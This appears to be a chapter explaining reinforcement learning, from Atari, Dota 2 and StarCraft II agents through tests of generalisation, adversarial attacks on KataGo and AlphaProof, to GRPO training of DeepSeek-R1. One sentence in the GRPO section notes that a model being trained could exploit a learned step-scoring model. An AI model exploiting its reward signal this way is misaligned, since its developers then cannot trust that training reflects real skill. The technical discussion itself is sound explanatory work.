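Q-learning works poorly when points are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before it scores anything. Random actions almost never achieve this, so Q-learning has no reward to pass back to earlier actions, and DQN scored zero. DeepMind's Agent57 added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned a family of policies, some of which explored while others pursued points, and a separate mechanism chose among them during training.

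*Agent57* (2020) reports scores above the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Some margins were narrow. In Skiing, where scores closer to zero are better, Agent57 averaged about −4,203 and the human benchmark was −4,337. The benchmark is a human tester's score, so exceeding it is a weaker achievement than beating a world champion.

Agent57 also needed a great deal of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57's scores after 1 billion and 90 billion frames per game. Playing 90 billion frames would take about 48 years without a break. In Alien, Agent57's score rose from 3,094 to 252,890 between those two points. MEME, a newer agent in the same comparison, scored 41,049 in Alien after only 200 million frames. Better algorithms could therefore reduce the practice required, but each game still needed its own training.

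### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero and sees only the parts of the map near the team's units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained an agent called OpenAI Five to play this game. A match lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions, each with an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero. A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves, with around 35 legal moves at a time.

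OpenAI Five controlled each of its five heroes with a copy of the same neural network, which chose actions without search and kept a running memory of the match. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy. In 80% of training games, the latest version played itself, and in the rest it played older versions. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

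#### Reward shaping

If winning were the only reward in Dota 2, training would have to identify which of 20,000 decisions had led to the win. OpenAI used *reward shaping*, which adds rewards and penalties for events that usually help or hurt a player's chances of winning. A win was worth 5 points, destroying an enemy barracks 6, each unit of gold 0.006 and a hero's death −1.

Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play. Destroying a barracks could therefore appear to be worth more than winning the match, but after 30 minutes it earned only about 1.3 points. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two teams could not both profit by collecting points together. The agent learned almost entirely without human games, but it still depended on human knowledge, because members of OpenAI's team had used what they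 knew about Dota 2 to choose what to reward at the start of the project.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing. The agent learned more slowly but consistently beat a program with handwritten rules. It reached 155 on OpenAI's skill scale, compared with about 100 for that program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. Competent play therefore didn't require intermediate rewards, but the experiment was too small to show whether a win-only reward could produce champion-level play.

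#### Restrictions and results

OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Handwritten rules decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to move the courier that delivers items. The network received the state of the match as about 16,000 numbers, not as an image of the screen. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds typical of people.

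OpenAI Five lost both of its matches against professionals at a tournament in August 2018. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins. Excluding those games, the win rate was about 99.0%.

These results support a claim of superhuman play in the restricted game, but they are weaker evidence of how the agent would fare against opponents who had time to study it. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm noted that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents as they gained experience against them. They suggested this was because the training methods, unlike CFR in two-player poker, do not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

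Dota 2's rules and OpenAI's network kept changing during the project, so the team saved time by adapting the existing agent more than 20 times instead of starting over. It later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, with about a fifth of the computing power used to train the old one. The new agent won more than 98% of games against the old one. However, the new run also benefited from settings that OpenAI had spent ten months refining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting from scratch.

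### StarCraft II

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies. They choose one of three races, each with different units and buildings. DeepMind's AlphaStar chose among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. Like OpenAI Five, it did not use tree search.

AlphaStar relied heavily on human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft. Learning to use aircraft well takes thousands of coordinated steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce. DeepMind therefore began by training AlphaStar to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players.

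During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar received the same scores as AlphaZero for a win, draw or loss. It sometimes received extra rewards for building units and structures in the same order as a human player. A penalty also discouraged it from moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation.

DeepMind measured how much human data helped in smaller experiments on one map with one race. An agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, while the game's own "Very Easy" opponent was rated 418. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936. Further training with reinforcement learning raised that rating to 1,020, or to 1,540 when the agent also had the penalty and the extra rewards.

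AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but in StarCraft II reinforcement learning worked only with a prior learned from human data, at least with the training used in these experiments. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a similarly complicated game, without imitation, but it had shaped rewards, handwritten rules and a reduced pool of heroes. The StarCraft II result is good evidence that a prior can help exploration, but not that it makes skill transfer beyond the game, since all the human data came from StarCraft II.

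#### The league

In StarCraft II, self-play can easily cycle back to old strategies, so DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a *league* of current and past agents. It trained three main agents, one for each race, to beat the whole league, and nine other agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

Main agents played difficult opponents more often. One rule made the chance of facing an opponent proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the rule favours difficult ones. If p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games chosen by this rule.

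Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once. Vinyals and colleagues' processing rates imply roughly a thousand years of play per agent. During training, the network that predicted the winner also received the opponent's information, which made its predictions more accurate. AlphaStar did not need that network in real matches.

#### Grandmaster rank

AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's public server. Its ratings were 6,275 with the Protoss race, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three placed it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

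Grandmaster rank does not mean superhuman play. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so the top 0.2% contained about 180 people. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who helped DeepMind with the project, was rated about 6,335, higher than any of the three agents. He wrote that AlphaStar's control of its units "doesn't feel superhuman".

An earlier version had beaten Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. That version played one race on one map, could act more freely and did not have to move a camera to see different areas. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype that used a camera then played Komincz once more and lost. For the public test, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and required it to use a camera.

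DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the final version of the system as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". The agents played all three races under conditions that a professional player had approved, but they used only four of the seven maps then in competition, and each race had its own agent. Because the matches were anonymous, opponents also had little chance to learn AlphaStar's weaknesses.

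### The game systems compared

In the table, "play only" means that the system used the game to generate experience but did not use its rules to look ahead.

| System | Hidden information | Simulator | Source of reward | Human data | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | Play and search | Win or loss | Expert games | Go only |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Play and search | Win or loss | None | Go only |
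| AlphaZero | No | Play and search | Win, draw or loss | None | One network per game |
| MuZero | No in board games; some in Atari | Play only; search used a learned model | Game result or score | None | One network per game |
| DeepStack | Yes | Solving and search | Chips won, through computed solutions | None | Two-player hold'em only |
| Libratus | Yes | Self-play and search | Chips won | None | Two-player hold'em only |
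| Pluribus | Yes | Self-play and search | Chips won | None | Six-player hold'em only |
| DQN | Some | Play only | Game score | None | One network per game |
| Agent57 | Some | Play only | Game score and a bonus for novelty | None | Separate run per game |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Play only | Win and shaped rewards | Almost none | Dota 2 only, with 17 heroes |
| AlphaStar | Yes | Play only | Win, draw or loss, and rewards for following human strategies | 971,000 games | StarCraft II only, with one main agent per race |

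## Tests of how far game agents and their methods carry

DeepMind, OpenAI and the poker researchers trained a separate agent for almost every game and rarely tried those agents on anything else, so their results don't show whether the agents' skill would have carried over. Other researchers tested this by giving trained agents altered versions of a familiar game, new levels and many games at once. DeepMind also applied AlphaZero's procedure to problems outside games, including arithmetic and mathematical proof.

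### Altered versions of a familiar game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A person who can play it can still play if the paddle sits slightly higher. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested whether a trained agent could too. They trained A3C, a reinforcement learning method from DeepMind, on standard Breakout and scored it on altered versions without further training. They also tested a version of A3C that received labels for the objects on the screen, and their own system, the Schema Network.

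| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C with object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C learns which action to take for a given screen. A Schema Network instead learns rules of cause and effect, such as which colours of brick earn a point when the ball hits them, and works backwards from a possible reward to the actions that would produce it. It scored 36.3 on the standard game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score.

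The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues were testing their own method, which needs a separate vision system to pick out the objects. They did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the table cannot show how much skill A3C lost. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million common in Atari research.

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) reports a better-controlled test. It used the alternative modes that came with many Atari cartridges. The games' designers had added these modes to entertain people, so the researchers could not have picked changes to suit their argument. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then tested it on other modes and compared it with agents trained from scratch on each of those modes.

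| Game and change | Trained on the default mode | Trained on the altered mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 518 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The strategy "go up and avoid the cars" works in every mode, but DQN evidently did not learn it. Its score fell from 31.4 to 15.8 when some cars sped up and slowed down, even though the screen looked the same. As the agent trained on the default mode, its score in the harder modes first rose and then fell. This suggests *overfitting*, in which a network learns details of its training tasks that do not hold elsewhere.

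Farebrother and colleagues repeated the training with *regularisation*. They penalised large network weights, as AlphaGo Zero's training did, and randomly switched off parts of the network so that it relied less on any one detail. This helped only a little when they tested the agents immediately. But after 50 million frames of practice on the new mode, most of the regularised agents beat agents trained from scratch for the same number of frames. With moving shields in Space Invaders, the score was 1,034 against 754. In Hero from level 5, it was 4,105 against 1,425, though an agent trained from scratch for twice as long reached 5,027. The networks had therefore learned something reusable about these games, even though their policies failed when the game changed.

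### How many levels an agent needs

A standard Atari game starts in nearly the same way every time, so an agent can do well by memorising what to do. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) removed that option by building CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent's only reward is a coin at the far end of the level, which it reaches by running past obstacles. The researchers varied the number of training levels but kept the total amount of practice the same.

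| Training levels | Training levels solved | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, the agent performed almost perfectly on them but failed a third of new levels. After training on 16,000, it did nearly as well on new levels as on training levels. Network design also mattered, and a smaller, simpler network trained on 16,000 levels solved only 87.6% of unseen ones. Agents needed even more training examples for randomly generated mazes, solving 87.5% of unseen mazes after training on 16,000 and 99.1% after training on 128,000.

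*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents needed to train on up to 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In many games, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on the training levels, probably because practice on easy levels helped with hard ones.

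The Procgen researchers also imitated the standard Atari set-up by giving agents the same levels in the same order in every game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

These experiments help separate the possible causes of narrowness. Every CoinRun agent started from random numbers, used the same learning algorithm and received the same very narrow reward. Only the number of training levels differed, and training on more levels produced agents that could play new ones instead of largely memorising those they had seen. A narrow reward and a blank start therefore do not by themselves prevent an agent from handling new situations. However, the new situations were all levels of the same game, and the experiments did not test whether a CoinRun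 agent could play any of the other 15 games.

### The Go program that amateurs can beat

An agent can also fail in the game it trained on. KataGo is a free Go program that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed during this training, and the adversary could use a copy of it to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the adversary.

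Its main method is the *cyclic attack*. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a closed ring, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it can no longer prevent the capture. The loss of so many stones usually decides the game.

The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo's search ran ten million simulations per move, more than 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman Go programs with it, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

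KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made attacks harder but did not stop them. A newly trained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. The developer then added positions from that adversary. The researchers trained another, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even at 65,536 simulations per move. The new attacks also used rings, but of different shapes. The researchers tried two further defences, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries and a different type of neural network, and found successful attacks on both.

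These results narrow the meaning of "superhuman". DeepMind and others used the word to mean that a program beats the best opponents who play in the usual way, which KataGo still does. Such a program can play some positions badly, and a human may be able to beat it. Self-play in Go does not provide the guarantee against losing that a Nash equilibrium provides in two-player poker.

The contest was also unfair to KataGo in some respects. The attacker could play millions of practice games against an unchanging copy of KataGo while querying its network. Nobody can do this with a human player such as Lee Sedol, and a person might also turn out to have exploitable habits under those conditions. Even so, the 2024 researchers note that humans find the cyclic positions easy to handle. A human professional who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game. KataGo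 had to train on many examples and still learned to handle only some rings.

### Many games in one network

When one network learns many games, practice at one might help it play another. It might also hurt, because changes that improve play in one game can disturb what the network has learned about the rest.

DeepMind tested both possibilities in *IMPALA* (2018), named after its training system. One set of tests used 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, including mazes, laser tag and following written instructions. DeepMind compared one network trained on all 30 tasks with 30 networks trained on one task each, and scored every task by

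$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{s-r}{h-r}\right),$$

where s is the agent's score, r is the score of random play and h is a human's. The single network averaged 46.5%, compared with 44.5% for the separate ones. It reached 49.4% when DeepMind also adjusted its settings automatically during training, which it did not do for the separate networks.

The effect of sharing varied widely between tasks. By the paper's scores for each task, the shared network that averaged 49.4% did better than the separate networks on 19 tasks, worse on eight and the same on three. Sharing raised the result from 67% to the maximum of 100% in a task that involved finding an object from a description of its location, but cut it from 94% to 29% in a foraging task on one fixed map. The foraging task rewards memorising the map, so a network trained only on that task had an advantage.

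Training one network on many games hurt performance much more in Atari than in the three-dimensional tasks. A single network trained on all 57 Atari games had a mean score of 177% of a human tester's, compared with 958% for separate networks that had the same amount of practice per game. In Breakout, the shared network scored 36, while the network trained only on that game scored 787. The three-dimensional tasks share a viewpoint, controls and physics, so a skill such as navigation is useful in many of them, whereas Atari games look different from one another and follow different rules. The shared network was also tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million parameters.

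Part of the damage came from how the training combined the games. A game that awards thousands of points produces larger adjustments to the network than one that awards ten, so training can end up favoring a few high-scoring games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a method that rescales each game's rewards so that all games have a similar influence on the training. With it, one network reached a median of 110% of human performance across the 57 games, up from 60% for the original version. Much of the apparent conflict between games therefore came from a fixable flaw in the training.

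#### Learning from recorded play

Two later systems handled more variety by imitating recorded play instead of learning by trial and error. Both used transformers, the type of network behind language models, and turned screens and button presses into sequences like text.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that can play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Most of its training data came from specialist agents, many of which had learned through reinforcement learning. Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. The specialists remained better at Atari, though Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network or a different training method might close that gap. Gato matched or beat the average human score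 in 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so in 44.

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one network at Google on recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games. Because the recordings included bad play from early in the agents' training, the network learned to predict the final score that each kind of play leads to. During a game, the researchers steered it towards actions that go with high scores. Over the middle half of its results, it averaged 126% of human performance, while the recordings averaged 101%. Networks trained on a single game still did better.

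Lee and colleagues also tested transfer to five games left out of training. They gave the network 1% of the usual recordings for each new game and trained it a little further. It did better than a conventional method that learned from the same recordings without first training on other games. Larger networks adapted better. However, the researchers trained the main network only once and left open whether it could play a new game with no additional training.

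Both systems learned from agents that had already mastered the individual games, so they don't show what reinforcement learning alone can achieve. They do show that one network can hold many unrelated skills, usually with some loss of performance on each. They provide less evidence that a network can combine those skills to play an unfamiliar game.

### Agents trained on families of tasks

DeepMind used XLand to test whether reinforcement learning could produce a more general agent if the training tasks varied enough. The program generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. One game might reward the agent for standing near a purple cube, and another for keeping a yellow ball out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives a description of the goal along with its view of the world.

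*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's paper on XLand, describes agents that trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They started with random weights and used no human data. The training program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, which served the same purpose as an equal opponent in self-play. DeepMind then tested the agents on new games, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on nearly every generated test task that was possible, though this is a low standard because an agent can earn some reward without playing well. With half an hour of further training, they also learned some difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn.

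The successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), had to learn new rules during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes tasks in which objects combine according to hidden rules. For example, a black pyramid might turn into the object the agent needs when it touches a yellow ball. The agent gets several attempts at each task, and a good agent uses the first ones to find out what the objects do and the later ones to collect the reward efficiently. AdA did this on new tasks in minutes, about as quickly as human players. Its network did not change during the task, but it kept track of what it had tried in a memory of recent events.

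AdA learned to experiment and remember the outcomes because DeepMind trained it on a huge variety of tasks and rewarded its results across several attempts at each. No fixed sequence of actions works on all of them, so experimenting earned the most reward. An agent that always faces the same task gets no extra reward for learning how to adapt to new ones.

The XLand agents and AdA are good evidence that narrow training tasks, not reinforcement learning itself, made the earlier agents narrow. Like AlphaZero, they started untrained and learned by trial and error from exact rewards, but they could handle tasks they had never seen. The comparison with AlphaZero is not a controlled experiment, because the networks and games also differed, but it is consistent with the CoinRun results, where only the number of levels changed.

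The new tasks still came from the same family as the training tasks, with the same physics, controls and kinds of object and goal. DeepMind did not show that the agents could do anything outside XLand. To extend an agent's range in this way, developers have to build a family of tasks wide enough to include what they want the agent to do, with a reward for each task. A program can generate these tasks and rewards for coloured shapes in a simulated room, but this would be much harder for legal advice.

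### Turning other problems into games

Meanwhile, DeepMind was testing how well the training procedure, rather than a trained agent, transfers to new problems. It adapted AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search to three problems outside games by describing each as a game with moves and a score.

#### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including when they run neural networks. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

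Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. A three-dimensional grid of numbers, 𝒯, records which products contribute to each entry of the answer. A method that uses R multiplications corresponds to a way of writing this grid as a sum of R simple pieces,

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \mathbf{u}_i \otimes \mathbf{v}_i \otimes \mathbf{w}_i,$$

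where **u**, **v** and **w** are lists of numbers and ⊗ means multiplying every combination of their entries. The player starts with 𝒯 and subtracts one piece per move. Each move costs a point, and the game ends when only zeros remain, so the best score corresponds to the method with the fewest multiplications. Any sequence of moves that reaches zero is automatically a correct method.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 equals 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

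AlphaDev applied the same approach to short computer programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each move adds one low-level instruction to a program. The score depends on whether the program sorts test lists correctly and on how short or fast it is. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best version its designers compared it with. Engineers added its routines to a standard library for the programming language C++. DeepMind reported speedups of up to 70% for very short lists but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

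AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are narrow systems, and neither can do the other's task. They can still have wide effects because anyone can use the algorithms they found, and many programs need to multiply matrices or sort numbers.

#### AlphaProof

AlphaProof brought a language model into the procedure. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. A proof starts from a goal, which is the statement to prove. The writer enters a command, called a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved. For example, if the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one tactic splits it into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

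Formal theorem proving resembles a board game, with the remaining goals as the position and tactics as the moves. But a tactic is a line of text, and there are infinitely many possible tactics, so a network like AlphaZero's could not assign a probability to each one. A language model can instead write a few plausible tactics for the search to try.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how DeepMind built the system.

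1. DeepMind trained a language model with 3 billion adjustable numbers to predict code and mathematical text, and then to imitate human proofs in Lean.
2. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations changed the meaning of the original problem, but a mistranslated statement is still something to prove or disprove.
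3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. Its network suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would take, and tree search used both to decide which lines to explore. When a tactic split a goal, the search had to prove all the parts.
4. Lean checked every attempt. Training then made the tactics from successful proofs more likely and improved the estimates of the remaining steps, and the improved network went on to harder statements.

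In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point below gold. However, people had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

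AlphaProof spent much of that time on more training. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations, such as simpler cases and related statements, and ran reinforcement learning on those before returning to the original. So even within mathematics, its best results depended on repeating reinforcement learning for individual problems.

AlphaProof is closer to today's reasoning models than AlphaZero because its network was first trained on human text. But it can only output Lean, so its results do not show whether training on proofs would improve a model's performance in other subjects.

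### Which kind of generality succeeded

Much the same combination of learning and search worked for board games, matrix multiplication, sorting and formal proof, though each problem needed new networks and new training. In every case, a program could score the attempts, and they took little compute to simulate, so these successes do not show that the method would work without those conditions. People also had to work out how to describe each problem as a game, which was a large part of the achievement in AlphaTensor's case.

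The range of situations an agent could handle depended on how varied its training was. Agents trained on one fixed game could fail when a few details changed, while those trained on thousands of levels could play new levels. Agents trained on a vast family of tasks could handle new tasks from that family. None of these agents carried its skill into an unrelated field.

That weakens the argument by precedent in one respect, because neither trial and error nor a narrow reward was enough to make an agent narrow. But the CoinRun and XLand agents gained their range from the tasks they were rewarded on, so their results don't show what happens when most of the variety comes from earlier training on text, as it does in a language model.

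## How reinforcement learning on a language model works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek's 2026 reports show what has changed since.

### The training loop

Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages and e-books. R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning, which repeated four steps.

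1. The model answers a question 16 times, writing out its working before each final answer. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program scores every answer. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. In programming, it runs tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its working between the correct markers.
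3. The training procedure compares each score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusts the network to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each adjustment uses 32 questions, or 512 answers.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's short run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words that often accompany checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of checking at this stage. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

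### The group-relative advantage

DeepSeek's method for steps 3 and 4 is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here r_i is the score of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary.

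Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of right answers.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
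|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, which helps the model learn from hard questions. But if the only answer marked correct in a group is a lucky guess or a marking error, training reinforces it just as strongly. When all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

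Training then adjusts the policy π to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The ratio ρ_i is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits how much training can gain from changing that ratio. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain until the model writes new answers. DeepSeek used a much looser limit of 10 for R1, because a low limit stopped the model from learning from many tokens.

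The last term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the base model without keeping it permanently close.

### One score for thousands of tokens

A reasoning model's solution to a mathematics problem can easily run to 6,000 tokens. If the solution is correct and its advantage is +1.73, GRPO applies that value to every token, including those in any wrong turns that the model later corrected. *Credit assignment* means working out which actions contributed to a result, and GRPO does it only by comparing many answers.

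If all eight answers in the example open with the same sentence, the two positive pushes on that sentence cancel the six negative ones, before any adjustment for length. If a step appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, the total push on it is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9. A step that appears in three wrong answers and no right ones gets about −1.7. Useful steps therefore tend to become more likely, but training may need many attempts to separate them from steps that just happened to appear in right answers.

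AlphaZero's search gave its network a separate target at each move, usually better than the network's own choice. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, uses two equally strong Go programs to show why learning is harder without such targets. They play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 because it happens to find a single better move. Training that rewards every move in the won games reinforces that move along with thousands that teach the program nothing. Jang adds that this method can still work with millions of games.

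Developers have tried to give more detailed feedback. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of the working, and a token's advantage depends on the scores from that point onwards. But this adds another learned score that the model being trained could exploit, and DeepSeek did not use this version for R1.

Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI used for Dota 2, instead trains a value model to predict the final score from a partial answer. This is hard when the reasoning is long, because the language model may later reverse what it has written. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory. Guo and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. It did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.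 In that experiment, GRPO's main benefit was that it was simpler and needed fewer computing resources.

Tree search is also difficult to transfer because AlphaZero's formula for choosing moves depends on how often the search has tried each one. Jang points out that a language model would almost never produce the same line of reasoning twice, so those counts would contain little information. He does not rule out that other forms of search might work. AlphaProof did use tree search with a language model, but it had Lean to check each step.

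### What the prior does for exploration

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a successful attempt only after the model has made one. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step offers 20 options, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/20)^10, or about once in 10^13 tries. At a million tries a second, the first success would take about four months on average.

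A model that already makes the right choice 60% of the time at each of ten steps completes the whole task with probability 0.6^10, or about once in 165 tries. If it makes 16 attempts at each of many such tasks, about one in eleven of these groups of attempts will contain a success that GRPO can reinforce. If training raises the model's accuracy at each step to 80%, it will complete the whole task about 11% of the time.

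Real text offers many more options at each step. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) choose from about 128,000 tokens, so random choices would produce a particular string of ten tokens about once in 10^51 tries. Many different texts can lead to the same right answer, which improves the odds, but a model choosing tokens at random would still almost never solve a mathematics problem. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because one of two random players will often win, so even its first games produced useful results.

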